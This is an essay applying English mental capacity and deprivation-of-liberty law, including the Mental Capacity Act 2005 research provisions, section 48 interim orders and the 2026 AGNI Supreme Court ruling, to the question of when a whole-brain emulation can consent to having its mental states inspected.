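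### When a scan is care and when it is research

Section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* could in principle cover a brain scan that a doctor orders to diagnose a patient. If researchers scan the same patient to test a new method or to learn about brain injuries in general, they must meet separate, stricter rules. As with the extra tube of Mr Hale's blood, the purpose determines which rules apply, even if both scans use the same machine and produce identical pictures.

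In England, the Royal College of Physicians' 2020 guidelines do not include fMRI or electrophysiology (EEG and similar recordings) in the standard assessment, and say that doctors should use them to look for covert awareness only in a registered research project. They add that such scans are not a "practicable step" that staff must take to help a patient make their own decision. The Mental Capacity Law and Policy post that quotes this passage was written by a member of the working group that drew up the guidelines. In practice the division between research and care is not absolute, since PC's hospital recorded her brain's responses to sights, sounds and touch to complement its bedside assessments and help predict her recovery.

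The guidelines also contain a general rule that would suit emulations well. Doctors should investigate a patient only if the result will change the patient's care and the investigation is in the patient's best interests. Curiosity or a vague wish to be thorough does not meet the first condition.

Other countries are less restrictive. Bodien and colleagues describe international guidelines that range from supporting these methods to asking for more research before doctors adopt them routinely, and Hawkins says that many professional societies now recommend routine testing. The English position made sense while only a few centres could use these methods. It is harder to defend for EEG, which staff can carry out at the bedside, and hardest for a patient like the man in the 2010 study. He could answer only with the help of the scanner, and the duty to help people decide is supposed to make such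 answers possible.

### What sections 30 to 34 require

Sections 30 to 34 of the Act govern "intrusive" research on people who lack capacity to consent to it. Research is intrusive if it would be unlawful to carry out on a person who could consent but had not. Trials of medicines have their own regulations.

Under section 31, a research ethics committee must approve the project, and may do so only if the project passes several tests. The research must concern a condition, or the treatment of a condition, that affects the person and impairs, or may impair, his mind or brain. Researchers must have reasonable grounds to believe that they could not do the research as effectively using only people who can consent. The research must also either have the potential to benefit the person without burdening him disproportionately, or aim to produce knowledge about the causes, treatment or care of the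 same or a similar condition.

The second condition has extra limits because the person may not benefit from the research. The risk to him must be negligible, and researchers must not significantly interfere with his freedom of action or privacy, or do anything unduly invasive or restrictive. The Act explicitly mentions privacy here, but not in section 5.

Section 32 requires the researcher to find a consultee, normally a relative or friend who cares for the person or takes an interest in his welfare, but not professionally or for pay. If there is no such person, the researcher nominates someone with no connection to the project. The consultee advises whether the person should take part and what the person would have felt about it, but does not consent on the person's behalf. If the consultee advises that the person would probably have declined, the researcher must leave the person out, or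 withdraw him if the project has begun. Special arrangements apply in emergencies, when there may be no time to consult.

Section 33 protects the person during the research. Researchers may not do anything he appears to object to, by resisting or otherwise, unless they intend it to protect him from harm or to relieve pain or discomfort. They must also respect any valid advance decision and any other statement he has made that they know about and he has not withdrawn. If he indicates in any way that he wants to leave the project, they must withdraw him without delay. They must assume that his interests outweigh those of science and society.

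This protection is weakest for the patients whom researchers try to find in the awareness studies, because these patients cannot move to pull away. A researcher who has just established that a patient can answer yes or no could partly make up for this by first asking whether the patient wants to stop. An emulation's operator should do the same as soon as he finds any signal that the emulation controls.

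Section 34 covers people who agree to research and later lose capacity, but only in projects that were already running when the rules came into force. It allows regulations that let researchers in those projects go on using certain data and samples. In a newer project, the researcher has to satisfy sections 31 to 33 once a participant can no longer consent, even if they joined willingly.

### Why the first emulations would count as research subjects

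A laboratory would probably make the first human emulation to find out whether it could be done. Nobody would know what a healthy emulation's states look like, so nobody could tell what a reading meant for its welfare. Each inspection would also test the method. If doctors may look for covert awareness only within research, even after two decades of studies on human brains, then a method with no track record should be limited to research too.

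Doctors may sometimes try an unproven procedure on one patient purely for his benefit, and novelty alone doesn't make that research. Likewise, an operator who saw an emulation screaming and looked inside to find the cause could fairly call this care. But he would very likely also record the result, compare it with results from other emulations and use it to improve the next one. When one act is both care and research, it is safer to apply the stricter rules for research, because the operator benefits from calling it care.

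Applied by analogy to emulations, those rules would require an operator to ask any emulation that could consent, and to accept a refusal. If the emulation could not consent, the study would have to concern something that impaired its mind, such as damage from a faulty scan, so the operator could not read it merely because it was the only one available. He would also have to show that he could not learn as much from emulations that could consent.

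The limit on interfering with privacy would probably be the hardest to meet. Reading someone's thoughts is a significant interference with privacy in any ordinary sense, so a reading that took in an emulation's memories or private reflections would fail the test even if it did no harm. The operator could not justify it by what it might teach about emulations in general, and would need to show that it might benefit the emulation being read and that the burden was proportionate. A much narrower reading, perhaps of a single signal known to accompany pain, might pass, but only after someone had done the research to identify the signal.

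Even if the volunteer whose brain the laboratory scanned had signed a form agreeing to all of this beforehand, it would not help the operator much. Under sections 30 to 33, a person's earlier refusal binds researchers after he loses capacity, but his earlier agreement does not release them from the committee, the consultee or the duty to stop. If the emulation is a new person rather than the volunteer, it has never agreed to anything.

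## When would an emulation count as unable to consent to inspection?

An operator who followed capacity law would consider an emulation's best interests only after finding that it could not decide for itself. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* does not require this, because it applies only to "a person". English law counts living human beings and bodies such as companies as persons, and an emulation is neither. Linssen and Koene (2025) argue in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that an accurate emulation would be a person just as we are and might have a claim to human rights, but Parliament has not adopted that view. An English court therefore cannot declare that an emulation lacks capacity, appoint someone to decide for it or order anyone to examine it, and an emulation's refusal has no legal effect. If Parliament extended the Act to emulations, much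 of the test for capacity would still apply, but the answers would depend heavily on the kind of emulation.

### A faithful copy of a competent adult

An emulation that accurately reproduced a competent adult's brain should be able to decide whatever the adult could. Its operator would have to presume capacity and accept a refusal, even if the inspection was quick and painless and might catch a fault early. O'Keeffe and Donnelly (2024), in *Informed consent for capacity assessment*, quote the judge Peter Jackson, who said that a person's autonomy operates in the space between an unwise decision and one the person lacks the capacity to make.

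Most adults can make most decisions, but the presumption of capacity doesn't depend on that. It applies in full to a man with advanced dementia, because its purpose is to make whoever wants to override him produce evidence. The presumption can therefore apply to early emulations too, even though they will probably be faulty and presuming that they are competent might be wrong most of the time. Requiring evidence matters more for an emulation, because its operator holds most of the evidence and has an interest in the result.

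Taken literally, though, the presumption of capacity could prevent anyone from checking it. O'Keeffe and Donnelly discuss work by Isabel Astrachan and colleagues, who point out that if we must treat people as having capacity until someone proves otherwise, we never have grounds for the assessment that might prove it. They prefer a staged approach, in which evidence that raises enough doubt suspends the presumption until an assessment restores or rebuts it. Hospitals already do something close to this, since NHS England's *Guidance to support implementation of the Mental Capacity Act in acute trusts* tells staff to assess capacity whenever they have reason to doubt that someone can make a specific decision at a specific time. For an emulation, tests showing that the scan had missed part of the volunteer's brain might suspend the presumption. Being an emulation should not be enough, just as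 a diagnosis alone is not enough for a human.

### Damaged and partial emulations

Linssen and Koene describe how damage could arise when software that turns brain scans into a wiring diagram misses connections between neurons. Researchers found such omissions when they checked a fruit fly larva's diagram by hand. Memories probably depend on these connections, so the omissions could erase or distort an emulation's memories, much as amnesia does. An emulation with this damage might not remember its own wedding but could still decide about an inspection, because it only has to retain the relevant information long enough to choose.

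A partial emulation could mislead an operator into thinking it can consent when it can't. One that reproduced little beyond the brain's language areas might fluently agree to anything without being able to weigh the consequences. To check, the operator would need to change the proposal and see whether the answers changed sensibly with it.

Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation, Emma, whose mental abilities develop in stages. Her makers average the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so at first her processing is incoherent and she can hardly have beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or in psychosis, and she plausibly has emotions and a disjointed stream of conscious thoughts. After another million years or so, she thinks coherently. In the dreamlike stage, she could already be suffering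 but would almost certainly lack capacity to decide about an inspection. Once she became coherent, her makers would have to ask for her consent and could not rely on their earlier finding that she lacked capacity.

### Does a coding fault count as an impairment?

The Act requires the inability to decide to come from "an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain". A software bug does not obviously qualify. An emulation has no biological brain, but the words "mind or brain" leave room for a mind without one. If an emulation has a mind, a fault that scrambles its reasoning disturbs the functioning of that mind. The cause need not be a disease or an injury. The Isle of Man Government's *Frequently Asked Questions The Capacity Act Code of Practice*, on the island's similar law, lists medication and intoxication among the reasons why capacity may fluctuate. If alcohol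 can be a cause, a program that miscalculates when neurons fire could be one too.

An emulation might also be confused because its operator chose cheap settings. Linssen and Koene explain that the software advances a simulated brain in small time steps and stores each value to a limited precision. Longer time steps and lower precision save money, but the inaccuracy can greatly change how the network behaves. An operator could therefore cause the confusion that he then gives as his reason for not asking for the emulation's consent. The duty to take all practicable steps to help should require him to try finer settings before concluding that it cannot decide. Halving the time step typically doubles the computation, which he could probably afford for one conversation.

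Some faults lie outside the mind. If the emulation can't follow an explanation because its simulated ears are faulty and it hears only noise, it needs the equivalent of a new hearing aid, and this is not evidence about its capacity. Faults inside and outside the mind may be hard to tell apart when one program simulates the brain, the body and the room.

O'Keeffe and Donnelly explain that the impairment requirement was meant to protect people without an impairment from inquiries into their capacity. Ireland's equivalent Act has no such requirement. The Irish test would suit emulations better in one respect, because nobody would have to argue about whether a bug was an impairment. But it would also make it easier for an operator to question the capacity of any emulation that refused inspection.

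### Children, animals and paused emulations

Child law is a better model for an emulation of a seven-year-old, because the Mental Capacity Act mostly applies from the age of 16. Parents normally consent to a young child's treatment, but under the 1985 *Gillick* ruling, a child under 16 who fully understands the proposal can consent for herself. The Children Act 1989 also allows a court to make a child assessment order, lasting up to seven days, when there is reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering significant harm and nobody is likely to find out without the order. A child with enough understanding to make an informed decision may still refuse the examination. Courts can also direct assessments during care proceedings, as a judge did in April 2025 for a girl and her parents (*C (A child) (Interim Separation: Residential Care)*, National Archives).

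An emulated child would have no legal parents, and the laboratory would be a poor substitute because it would be the one asking to inspect the child. The child's age would also be uncertain. At 100 times normal speed, an emulated ten-year-old would live through six years in about three weeks, but would still have a ten-year-old's brain if the software did not model growth. The operator should judge the child's ability to consent by what the child understands, as the *Gillick* rule does, and not by its date of birth.

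The capacity test would be pointless for an emulated animal because every animal would fail it. Animal-welfare law starts from suffering instead. Under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, an inspector who reasonably believes that an animal is suffering may enter premises, other than a private home, to find it and relieve its distress. Signs of distress would likewise be a sensible condition for inspecting an emulated mouse. However, the Act covers only vertebrates, and the animals closest to being emulated are worms and flies. Bradley and Saad note that researchers have only recently begun to simulate the whole brain of even a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons, and that they do so imperfectly and for a limited range of behaviours.

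A paused emulation understands nothing, so it resembles a patient under anaesthetic. But anyone deciding a patient's best interests must consider whether and when he is likely to regain capacity, and an operator can restart a paused emulation at any time. If the inspection can wait, the operator should restart the emulation and ask. Pausing it to read it without asking would be like sedating a patient to avoid hearing him refuse. The exception is an emulation paused during a seizure or a panic. Restarting it merely to ask could prolong its distress, and reading the stored states first might be kinder.

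### Joan

An emulation that may be able to decide, but has no easy way to tell anyone, is a harder case. Suppose a laboratory scans the brain of an adult volunteer and runs an emulation, which the staff call Joan, at 100 times normal speed. An hour in the laboratory is just over four days for Joan. She has a simulated body and lives in a simulated house. Staff send her recorded messages, which the software plays at her speed. She seems to understand them, since she usually looks at the cup or the door when a voice mentions it. But when she tries to speak she produces only broken syllables, and her writing is a scrawl. Lately she has spent long periods holding her head. The staff want to read the states in which pain would show, and Joan has to decide whether to let them.

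They should begin by slowing Joan to normal speed. Otherwise, an assessor who took ten minutes to prepare his next question would keep her waiting for nearly 17 hours, and gaps that long in a conversation would strain anyone's memory. Slowing her would also free computing power, so the same machine could run the model in far shorter time steps, which might clear up any confusion caused by coarse settings.

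To understand the proposal, Joan has to grasp what the staff would read, who would see it, and what might happen if she refused, including that a fault they could have fixed might keep hurting her. The staff can explain this in short sentences with pictures, then ask her to look at the picture that matches each point. They should rearrange the pictures and reverse some of the questions, because people with damaged language can often guess the right answer from tone of voice and context.

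The staff can leave the pictures in front of her to help her retain the information. It is harder to tell without speech whether she can use or weigh it. They could offer her different versions of the inspection. If she rejected one that included her memories but accepted one limited to pain, she would evidently be responding to the difference. If she rejected them all, she might just dislike the idea, so the staff could not treat that as a failure to weigh the information.

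To communicate her decision, she only needs to look at a card marked "yes" or "no". If her gaze is unreliable, the staff could try a large button, or ask for help from a speech therapist or a relative of the volunteer who might recognise a gesture. They could also borrow the method Owen's team used to find covert awareness, asking her to imagine playing tennis for "yes" and reading only that signal.

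If Joan's answers on the cards are consistent, she probably has capacity, and the staff must do as she says. If she picks the right card only slightly more often than chance, she might not understand, might keep forgetting, or might be unable to control her eyes. The staff would then have good reason to doubt her capacity but would not have shown that she lacks it, and an occasional "yes" would not be enough for consent. The Supreme Court recently ruled that a person without capacity can validly accept confinement, as summarised in 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026), but that ruling concerns liberty and does not lower the test for consent to an inspection.

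A court can sometimes reach a conclusion about a person's capacity without any answers from them. O'Keeffe and Donnelly describe a 2023 case about RL, a prisoner who was severely malnourished from refusing food and had almost entirely stopped communicating. Relying on his psychiatrist and mother, the judge found that he could neither weigh the relevant information nor communicate a decision.

### Looking inside to find out whether one may look

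Unlike RL's psychiatrist, Joan's staff could read her states to see whether she follows the explanation or is silently refusing. But she has not agreed to that reading, and whether they need her agreement depends on what they would learn from it.

Human assessors face a milder version of this problem. O'Keeffe and Donnelly argue that a capacity assessment is itself an intervention and generally needs separate consent, because the person may lose the right to decide as a result. They describe it as asking people to open the "cognitive bonnet" and expose the workings of their minds, so far as that is ever possible. An operator could come much closer to doing this literally with an emulation, so the case for asking first is stronger.

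Under the Act's code of practice, nobody should be forced or threatened into undergoing an assessment. If a person lacks capacity to agree or refuse, the assessment can normally go ahead as long as she does not object and it is in her best interests. O'Keeffe and Donnelly criticise this rule for assuming that a person lacks capacity before anyone has assessed her. They prefer the Irish code, which says that when a person is unable to consent, the assessor must consider whether the assessment is needed now and will benefit her.

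Refusing an assessment does not show incapacity either, since a person who wants to keep control of a decision has good reason to refuse. The New Law Journal reports that in 2025 the Court of Protection reaffirmed this in *Macpherson v Sunderland City Council* and gave little weight to expert opinions based only on documents. An engineer who studied logs of Joan's states without speaking to her would be in much the same position as those experts.

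Reading Joan secretly would produce even weaker evidence. O'Keeffe and Donnelly describe a 2020 case, *DP v Hillingdon*, in which an assessor told a man that the visit was to assess his care needs, but not that it would also assess his capacity. Mr Justice Hayden thought that such a failure to explain would probably be fatal to the conclusion about capacity, or at least gravely undermine it. An explanation gives the person a fair chance to show what she can do, and Joan would not get that chance if the staff read her without telling her.

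Reading Joan to learn whether she objects makes even less sense, because if she does, the staff have already done what she objects to. It would be like opening her letters to check whether she minds. Reading a copy of Joan instead would not help, because the copy would have the same objection and the same claim to be asked.

The staff can avoid most of this by reading only signals that Joan sends on purpose, such as the imagined tennis. They also don't need to read her thoughts to establish incapacity, because she fails the fourth part of the test if she cannot communicate a decision by any means after all practicable help and the cause is an impairment of her mind.

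### Section 48 and its limits

Under section 48 of the Act, the Court of Protection may make an order while an application is pending, before it has decided whether the person has capacity. There must be "reason to believe" that the person lacks capacity in the matter, the matter must be within the court's powers, and it must be in the person's best interests to act without delay. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* confirm that the court can make such an order before evidence of incapacity is available. 39 Essex Chambers' *Hywel Dda University Health Board v P & Anor* describes these orders as routine.

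By analogy, a court could let the staff carry out a limited reading to assess Joan without first finding that she lacked capacity. This partly removes the circularity and takes the decision away from the laboratory. But according to Bevan Brittan's *DP v London Borough of Hillingdon*, the court should make an interim order to gather information only if there is a sufficiently clear evidential basis for it, so curiosity about what Joan was thinking would not be enough.

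Judges disagree about how strong the reason to believe that someone lacks capacity must be. In *DP v Hillingdon*, Hayden said that the words need no gloss, that the court must examine all the evidence, and that the presumption of capacity still applies. Cornerstone Barristers' *Court of Protection* reports that he had earlier doubted whether even a serious possibility of incapacity was enough. In 2023 Mr Justice Mostyn set the threshold at a likelihood of at least 25%. His case concerned LD, a man in his forties with Down's syndrome whose mother kept him upstairs, and whom the council wanted to remove from home to assess him. In *Section 48 orders in the Court of Protection*, Lindsey (2023) objects that Mostyn relied mostly on cases from quite different contexts, and that the council could have sought an assessment without removing LD. But she credits him with honesty, because judges routinely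 make interim findings of incapacity, sometimes on very little evidence.

If half of the laboratory's earlier emulations had lacked capacity, a court might put the likelihood that Joan lacked it above the 25% threshold before anyone had spoken to her. Hayden's approach is safer because it directs the court to the evidence about Joan herself.

Morgan (2024) dealt with a real case of the circle in *Hywel Dda University Health Board v P & Anor*. P was nearly 19, autistic and probably learning disabled, and lived with a mother who kept the windows locked. P had refused an assessment of her needs, and the council accepted the refusal as valid without formally assessing her capacity to refuse. The judge said that "an unhelpful circularity" had crept into the council's approach. The health board wanted to take P away from home to assess her. The judge accepted that P had difficulty making decisions,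 but the evidence did not show that her autism or learning disability was the cause. Her mother's control and her lack of experience might explain it. P had once told a psychologist that she wanted to live elsewhere, but the only other place she could name was a hospital where she had spent about a day.

Section 48 therefore did not apply, even with its low threshold. The judge instead used the High Court's inherent jurisdiction, an older power to protect vulnerable adults outside the Act, and ordered that professionals could see P at home. She refused to have P removed without knowing P's wishes.

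Section 48 would likewise not cover Joan if her difficulty came from garbled sound, or from the laboratory's failure to tell her what an inspection was, because she would have no impairment of the mind. The court could not use its inherent jurisdiction instead, because that does not extend to software.

Court timetables would be another problem. The health board applied on 28 February 2024 and the judge gave her decision on 22 July, 145 days later. At Joan's speed that would be almost 40 years. The next hearing was eight days after the decision, or more than two years for Joan. Ireland's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* contains a similar power and requires a time limit on every interim order, but this would protect Joan only if the court measured the limit in her subjective time. The court could tell the laboratory to slow or pause her until the hearing, but that would seriously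 interfere with her life before anyone had shown that she lacked the capacity to refuse it.

The most basic difficulty is that an interim order should leave the final decision open, but reading Joan's private thoughts to find out whether she can refuse would not. If P turned out to have capacity, the assessors could leave and she could go on refusing, whereas the staff would already have read Joan's thoughts by the time they learned that she could refuse. A court should therefore use an interim order only for a much narrower reading than the one in dispute, such as checking whether signals from her brain reach her simulated mouth.

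## Does it matter whether an emulation that lacks capacity seems content or objects?

If Joan's staff find that she lacks the capacity to decide about an inspection, her "yes" would not be consent, and her "no" would not bind them as a competent refusal would. She might still show that she accepted the inspection or hated it. In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court changed how much such attitudes count when carers confine someone who lacks capacity, and its decision is the closest English law comes to an answer for Joan.

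### A gilded cage

The old rule came from a 2014 decision, *Cheshire West*, about three people with learning disabilities. MIG lived with a foster mother she called "Mummy", went to college and had never tried to leave on her own. Her sister MEG lived in a small NHS home, where she took tranquillisers for anxiety and staff sometimes restrained her. P, a man of 38, lived in a staffed bungalow near his mother, and staff sometimes restrained him too. None of them had the capacity to decide where to live.

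The Supreme Court had to decide whether these arrangements deprived them of their liberty and so needed approval and review by a court or other authority. Under the "acid test" that Baroness Hale set out for the majority, carers deprive a person of liberty if they keep her under continuous supervision and control and she is not free to leave. All three cases met the test, though the justices divided four to three over the sisters. It made no difference that a person seemed content, that her home was as normal as possible or that her carers meant well. "A gilded cage is still a cage", Hale wrote. She reasoned that an arrangement that would deprive her of her own liberty must also deprive a disabled person of theirs. She added that people this vulnerable need regular independent checks on whether their care is good for them.

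The lawyers on all sides accepted that people who lacked capacity to decide on their care could not consent to confinement either, so the Court based its test on an assumption it had not examined.

The test was simple and covered a very large number of people. In the year before the decision, hospitals and care homes made about 13,700 referrals for a DoLS authorisation. In 2023–24 England had 332,455, with a backlog of 123,790. Assessors had to visit residents who were happy where they were, and to share the residents' diagnoses and details of their behaviour with officials. Many other residents waited so long for an authorisation that, under the 2014 test, their homes were confining them unlawfully.

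### What the Supreme Court changed

Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to issue a code under which people without capacity could consent to confinement by showing that they were content with it. The region's attorney general asked the Supreme Court whether this would be lawful, and the UK health secretary joined the case to argue that the acid test was wrong. On 2 June 2026, in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (AGNI), seven justices unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. Sales and Simler (2026) wrote the judgment.

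The new test is "multifactorial", meaning no single factor decides the question. A decision-maker starts with the person's actual situation and considers the type of restrictions, how long they last, how carers impose them, how they affect the person, why they exist and how normal the home is. In borderline cases, it helps to consider how closely the arrangements resemble a prison cell. Supervision and lack of freedom to leave still matter but are no longer enough.

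The Court also rejected the assumption that a person who lacks capacity cannot give valid consent. She can if she is conscious of her surroundings, has a basic understanding of her living circumstances, can express a view about them in some way and shows that she accepts them. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) lists this assumption among six errors in the 2014 decision.

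The justices took this from the European Court of Human Rights, whose decisions depend on what a person understands and wants. In *Mihailovs v Latvia*, a man's wife, who was his legal guardian, had him placed in a care home. He objected and tried to get out. He later moved to a more open home and refused to leave because he was satisfied there. The European Court found that the first home had deprived him of his liberty and the second had not, because he had tacitly agreed to stay. Sales and Simler concluded that silence can amount to consent only if the person understands the situation and has had a realistic opportunity to object.

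Someone who cannot compare two care plans may still know whether the place where she lives feels like home or like detention. In justifying the rule, the justices called this a basic aspect of human experience and saw no good reason to discount the person's own view of it.

Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), three barristers who had appeared on opposing sides of the case, summarise in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* the results for the original three people. They report that the Court now thought neither MIG nor MEG had lost her liberty, because both were happy and lived as normally as they could. It reserved its opinion on P, though it thought some features of his case pointed the same way.

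### Objection, sedation and doubt

If a person is confined and shows that she objects, her carers are probably depriving her of her liberty. The justices explained that overruling someone leads to arguments, distress and sometimes physical force, and that this coercion makes a care home resemble a prison.

If she objects, her carers need authorisation, which brings independent assessors, a representative and access to a court, but her objection does not release her. If she is content, they may not need any of this.

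Compliance by itself may carry little weight, especially if carers give the person drugs that can suppress an objection. The man in *HL v United Kingdom* never tried to leave the hospital, but staff had sedated him and were ready to detain him formally if he did. In *Storck v Germany*, a woman had repeatedly tried to escape from a clinic that gave her strong medication. The European Court held that she could not be considered to have agreed to stay, even if the drugs had left her unable to consent. Sales and Simler concluded that her earlier attempts to flee still counted as an objection after she became unable to object.

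Sedation does not always rule out consent. MEG's apparent happiness still counted although she took tranquillisers, because they were not given to stop her forming a view and did not seem to have done so. The Court held that consent should not be inferred where there is serious doubt about what a person thinks.

The law treats people who cannot form or express any view differently. The Court held that carers do not deprive a person of liberty if she is permanently unconscious, minimally conscious or so disabled that she cannot form the idea of leaving, because they are not stopping her from doing anything she could otherwise do. It adopted the former judge Anselm Eldergill's phrase "mere inability is not lack of freedom." A sleeping prisoner is still detained, but the law presumes that an unconscious patient in ordinary hospital care is not, unless there is evidence that he is or that he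 clearly would object.

The reasoning is convincing for a patient with no awareness, but weaker for minimally conscious patients, who by definition have some. They may dislike where they are even if they cannot leave. PC cried and grimaced, and Bodien and colleagues found patients who followed commands in a scanner but not at the bedside. The justices mentioned people who are mentally alert but cannot move, and expressly left open what duties the state owes them.

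### Two early cases

Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) reports the fullest attempt so far by a lower court to apply the decision. Judge Burrows considered the case of AR, a 25-year-old autistic man with a moderate to severe learning disability who had lived in a care placement since May 2025. He found that AR's circumstances did not amount to confinement, partly because AR would need close supervision and control of his movements wherever he could live safely, and so would never be free to leave. Under the acid test, the same facts would have strongly supported a finding of confinement.

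Burrows also saw a danger in comparing every regime to a prison cell, because a very restrictive one might escape notice if the building had no bars on its windows and staff described it in homely terms. He thought genuine contentment could amount to consent but mere acquiescence might not.

The result was different for a man in a care home in Kingston upon Thames, whose hearing Maier (2026) observed and describes in *When compliance is not consent*. The man had a brain injury from a fall and wanted to go back to his family, but everyone involved agreed that he could not live there safely. The home locked its doors, staff supervised him almost constantly and checked on him hourly, and he took lorazepam, a sedative. He had resisted care in the past but now took his medicines without protest. District Judge Clarke held that the home was depriving him of his liberty. His objections were on record,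 and the drugs cast doubt on any apparent change of mind.

His own barrister complained that the council had no up-to-date evidence of his wishes. The judge answered that even if he now seemed to consent, the sedation would probably make the consent invalid. This protects him, since he keeps his independent checks. But while he takes the drug, his present attitude can hardly help to show that he consents, whereas an old objection can still count as evidence that he doesn't. Objection therefore carried more weight than acceptance at this hearing, although the Court had described them as almost equally powerful.

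Neither decision settles much, because both judges applied a test that depends on the facts. Maier, who represents care home residents, worries more about people who take no sedatives. Some of her clients have stopped resisting because complying makes their days easier or because they are tired, and nothing on their medication charts would alert a judge to this.

### The charities' warning and the government's guidance

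Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society had warned the Supreme Court of this problem. They said that people with learning disabilities may hide their feelings, agree with whoever is asking, or comply because they fear what will happen otherwise. They called a test of someone's "positive attitude" to care subjective and hopelessly vague. Their strongest point was that when a resident is found to be content, the restrictions stay the same, but the resident loses the independent representative and the right to challenge those restrictions in court.

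The justices accepted that there would be hard cases but would not ignore everyone's views just because some people's are hard to discover. They also replied that residents keep other protections, including Article 8, regular care reviews and the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. That reply is only partly satisfying, because a resident who depends on his carers may need someone else to notice that those protections have failed. The DoLS procedure brings him such a person without his having to ask.

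Wells (2026) argues in *The Discipline of Reasons* that the Court may have permitted a breach of Magna Carta's guarantee that nobody shall be detained except by the law of the land. Kelly and colleagues explain that nobody can take the decision to the European Court of Human Rights because it did not determine any particular person's rights, so there is no "victim" to bring a claim.

The government had asked for the acid test to be dropped, but it responded cautiously to the judgment. On 15 June the Department of Health and Social Care (2026), in *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*, told care providers that the new test applied at once and would probably reduce authorisations significantly in the long term. It said that for now they should refer borderline cases for review, including residents who seem content only on some days. It also promised interim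 guidance with worked examples.

The department told staff that compliance does not automatically mean consent, and that they should ask how they know what the person understands and wants. Finding out may take several visits, a search through care notes and conversations with family. Signs of objection include trying to leave, pushing staff away and refusing care. Staff should also look for reasons why someone might stay quiet, such as sedation, fear of the consequences or not wanting to be a burden. This guidance addresses much of what the charities said about evidence, but not their objection that a resident whom staff wrongly judge to be content may never see an independent assessor.

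### Contentment with a home is not agreement to be read

AGNI applies most directly to where an emulation lives. Every emulation must run on a computer, and that dependence alone would not deprive it of liberty, by the reasoning in AR's case. An operator who sealed it in a simulated house and blocked its messages to the outside would add restrictions that its condition did not require. Even then, if it had a basic understanding that it was shut in and was content to stay, AGNI would suggest, by analogy, that the operator did not need outside authorisation to keep it there.

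An emulation's contentment should not count as permission for its operator to read its states. Part of the case for AGNI is that assessments can upset people and expose their private lives to officials, and accepting a resident's contentment keeps those officials away. If an emulation's contentment permitted inspection, it would have less privacy because the operator could examine it.

Sales and Simler also distinguished valid consent to confinement from consent that waives a Convention right. Confinement is a deprivation of liberty only if there is no valid consent, so carers of a contented resident may have nothing to justify under Article 5. A waiver must be free and fully informed, and ordinarily requires legal capacity. The Court did not extend the lower standard for valid consent to private life. It cited a textbook that treats a forcible psychiatric examination as an interference with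 private life even when doctors do it to protect the patient's health. By analogy, reading an emulation that cheerfully put up with it would still invade its privacy, and the operator would still have to justify doing so.

A resident's mood is some evidence of how a locked door affects her, because she lives with it every day. An emulation feels nothing when an operator copies its states, so its good mood is no evidence of what it thinks about the copying. The Court held that a restriction is less likely to be a deprivation of liberty if the person does not experience it as a major intrusion. Applied to inspection, this reasoning would make completely secret readings the easiest to justify. But someone whose carer secretly reads her diary loses privacy even if she never finds out.

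The Court's view of unconscious people cannot transfer to emulations either. An emulation that can form no view about anything may have no freedom of movement to lose, but it could still hold memories that the person it copies never told anyone. A doctor must keep an unconscious patient's secrets, even though the patient can't object or feel the harm.

The principle behind AGNI is a better guide here than its rule. The justices thought that respecting people's dignity meant taking their views seriously even when they lacked capacity, and they noted that Article 8 may require carers to seek those views. An operator should therefore take into account what an emulation says about each inspection.

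He should be slow to infer from silence that the emulation does not object. On the reasoning in *Mihailovs*, it would need a realistic opportunity to object, meaning that it knows about the inspection and can reach someone who will act on what it says. If staff read Joan's messages only once a day, she waits more than three months of her own time for each reply. By then she might have stopped complaining for the same reason as Maier's clients.

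### Contentment on demand

An operator who can change the values that represent an emulation's mood could also make it content, for example by turning down its anxiety just before asking whether it objects to being read. This resembles sedating a care home resident before an assessor visits, but it would be harder to detect and could have a greater effect.

A sedated resident may slur his words or fall asleep, his medication chart lists the dose, and the drug wears off. An edited emulation could be alert and articulate, and the change could be permanent. Sedation tends to leave an assessor without evidence because the person says little, but an edited emulation could give false evidence by sincerely saying that it was happy to be read. The operator might remove only the objection, which no tranquilliser can do.

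Some changes would be legitimate. A fault that kept an emulation in constant panic might prevent it from thinking about anything, and correcting the fault could be like giving a patient an antidepressant that helps him make up his own mind. MEG's case suggests asking why the operator made the change and whether the emulation can still object after it. To test whether it can, someone could propose something that the emulation has good reason to dislike. If it accepts that as readily as the inspection, its acceptance of the inspection is worthless as evidence. *Storck* suggests a further rule, that an objection made before an edit should stand unless something other than the edit better explains the change of mind.

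Bradley and Saad's Emma is a more difficult case, because her makers shape her while her mind is still forming, so there may be no earlier objection to honour. By the time she consents to how they treat her, they have shaped that consent through deception and brainwashing. She cannot have accepted the monitoring they hide from her, and their influence over her opinions is reason enough for serious doubt about the rest of what she accepts. Someone who applied AGNI carelessly might still pass her, because she is conscious, has a basic grasp of her situation and says that she accepts it.

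Emma's agreement is very poor evidence of what she would have thought without her makers, because they benefit from it and control both her mind and what she learns about the world. Parents may also shape their children into people who approve of their upbringing, but they can't adjust a child until she gives the answer they want, and the child meets other people who may tell her something different.

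Her happiness can still be real. An edit that really relieves an emulation's distress may leave it better off, which matters to anyone who cares about its welfare. But it may be happy without having given anyone permission to make the edit.

### How much each should weigh

An objection deserves much more weight than apparent contentment. An operator has little reason to manufacture an objection, since it stands in his way. It also needs less interpretation, because an emulation that hides, begs the staff to stop or fills its mind with noise whenever a reading is due is showing that it objects, even if it can't explain why. An operator who wrongly respects an objection can usually ask again later, but he cannot undo a reading.

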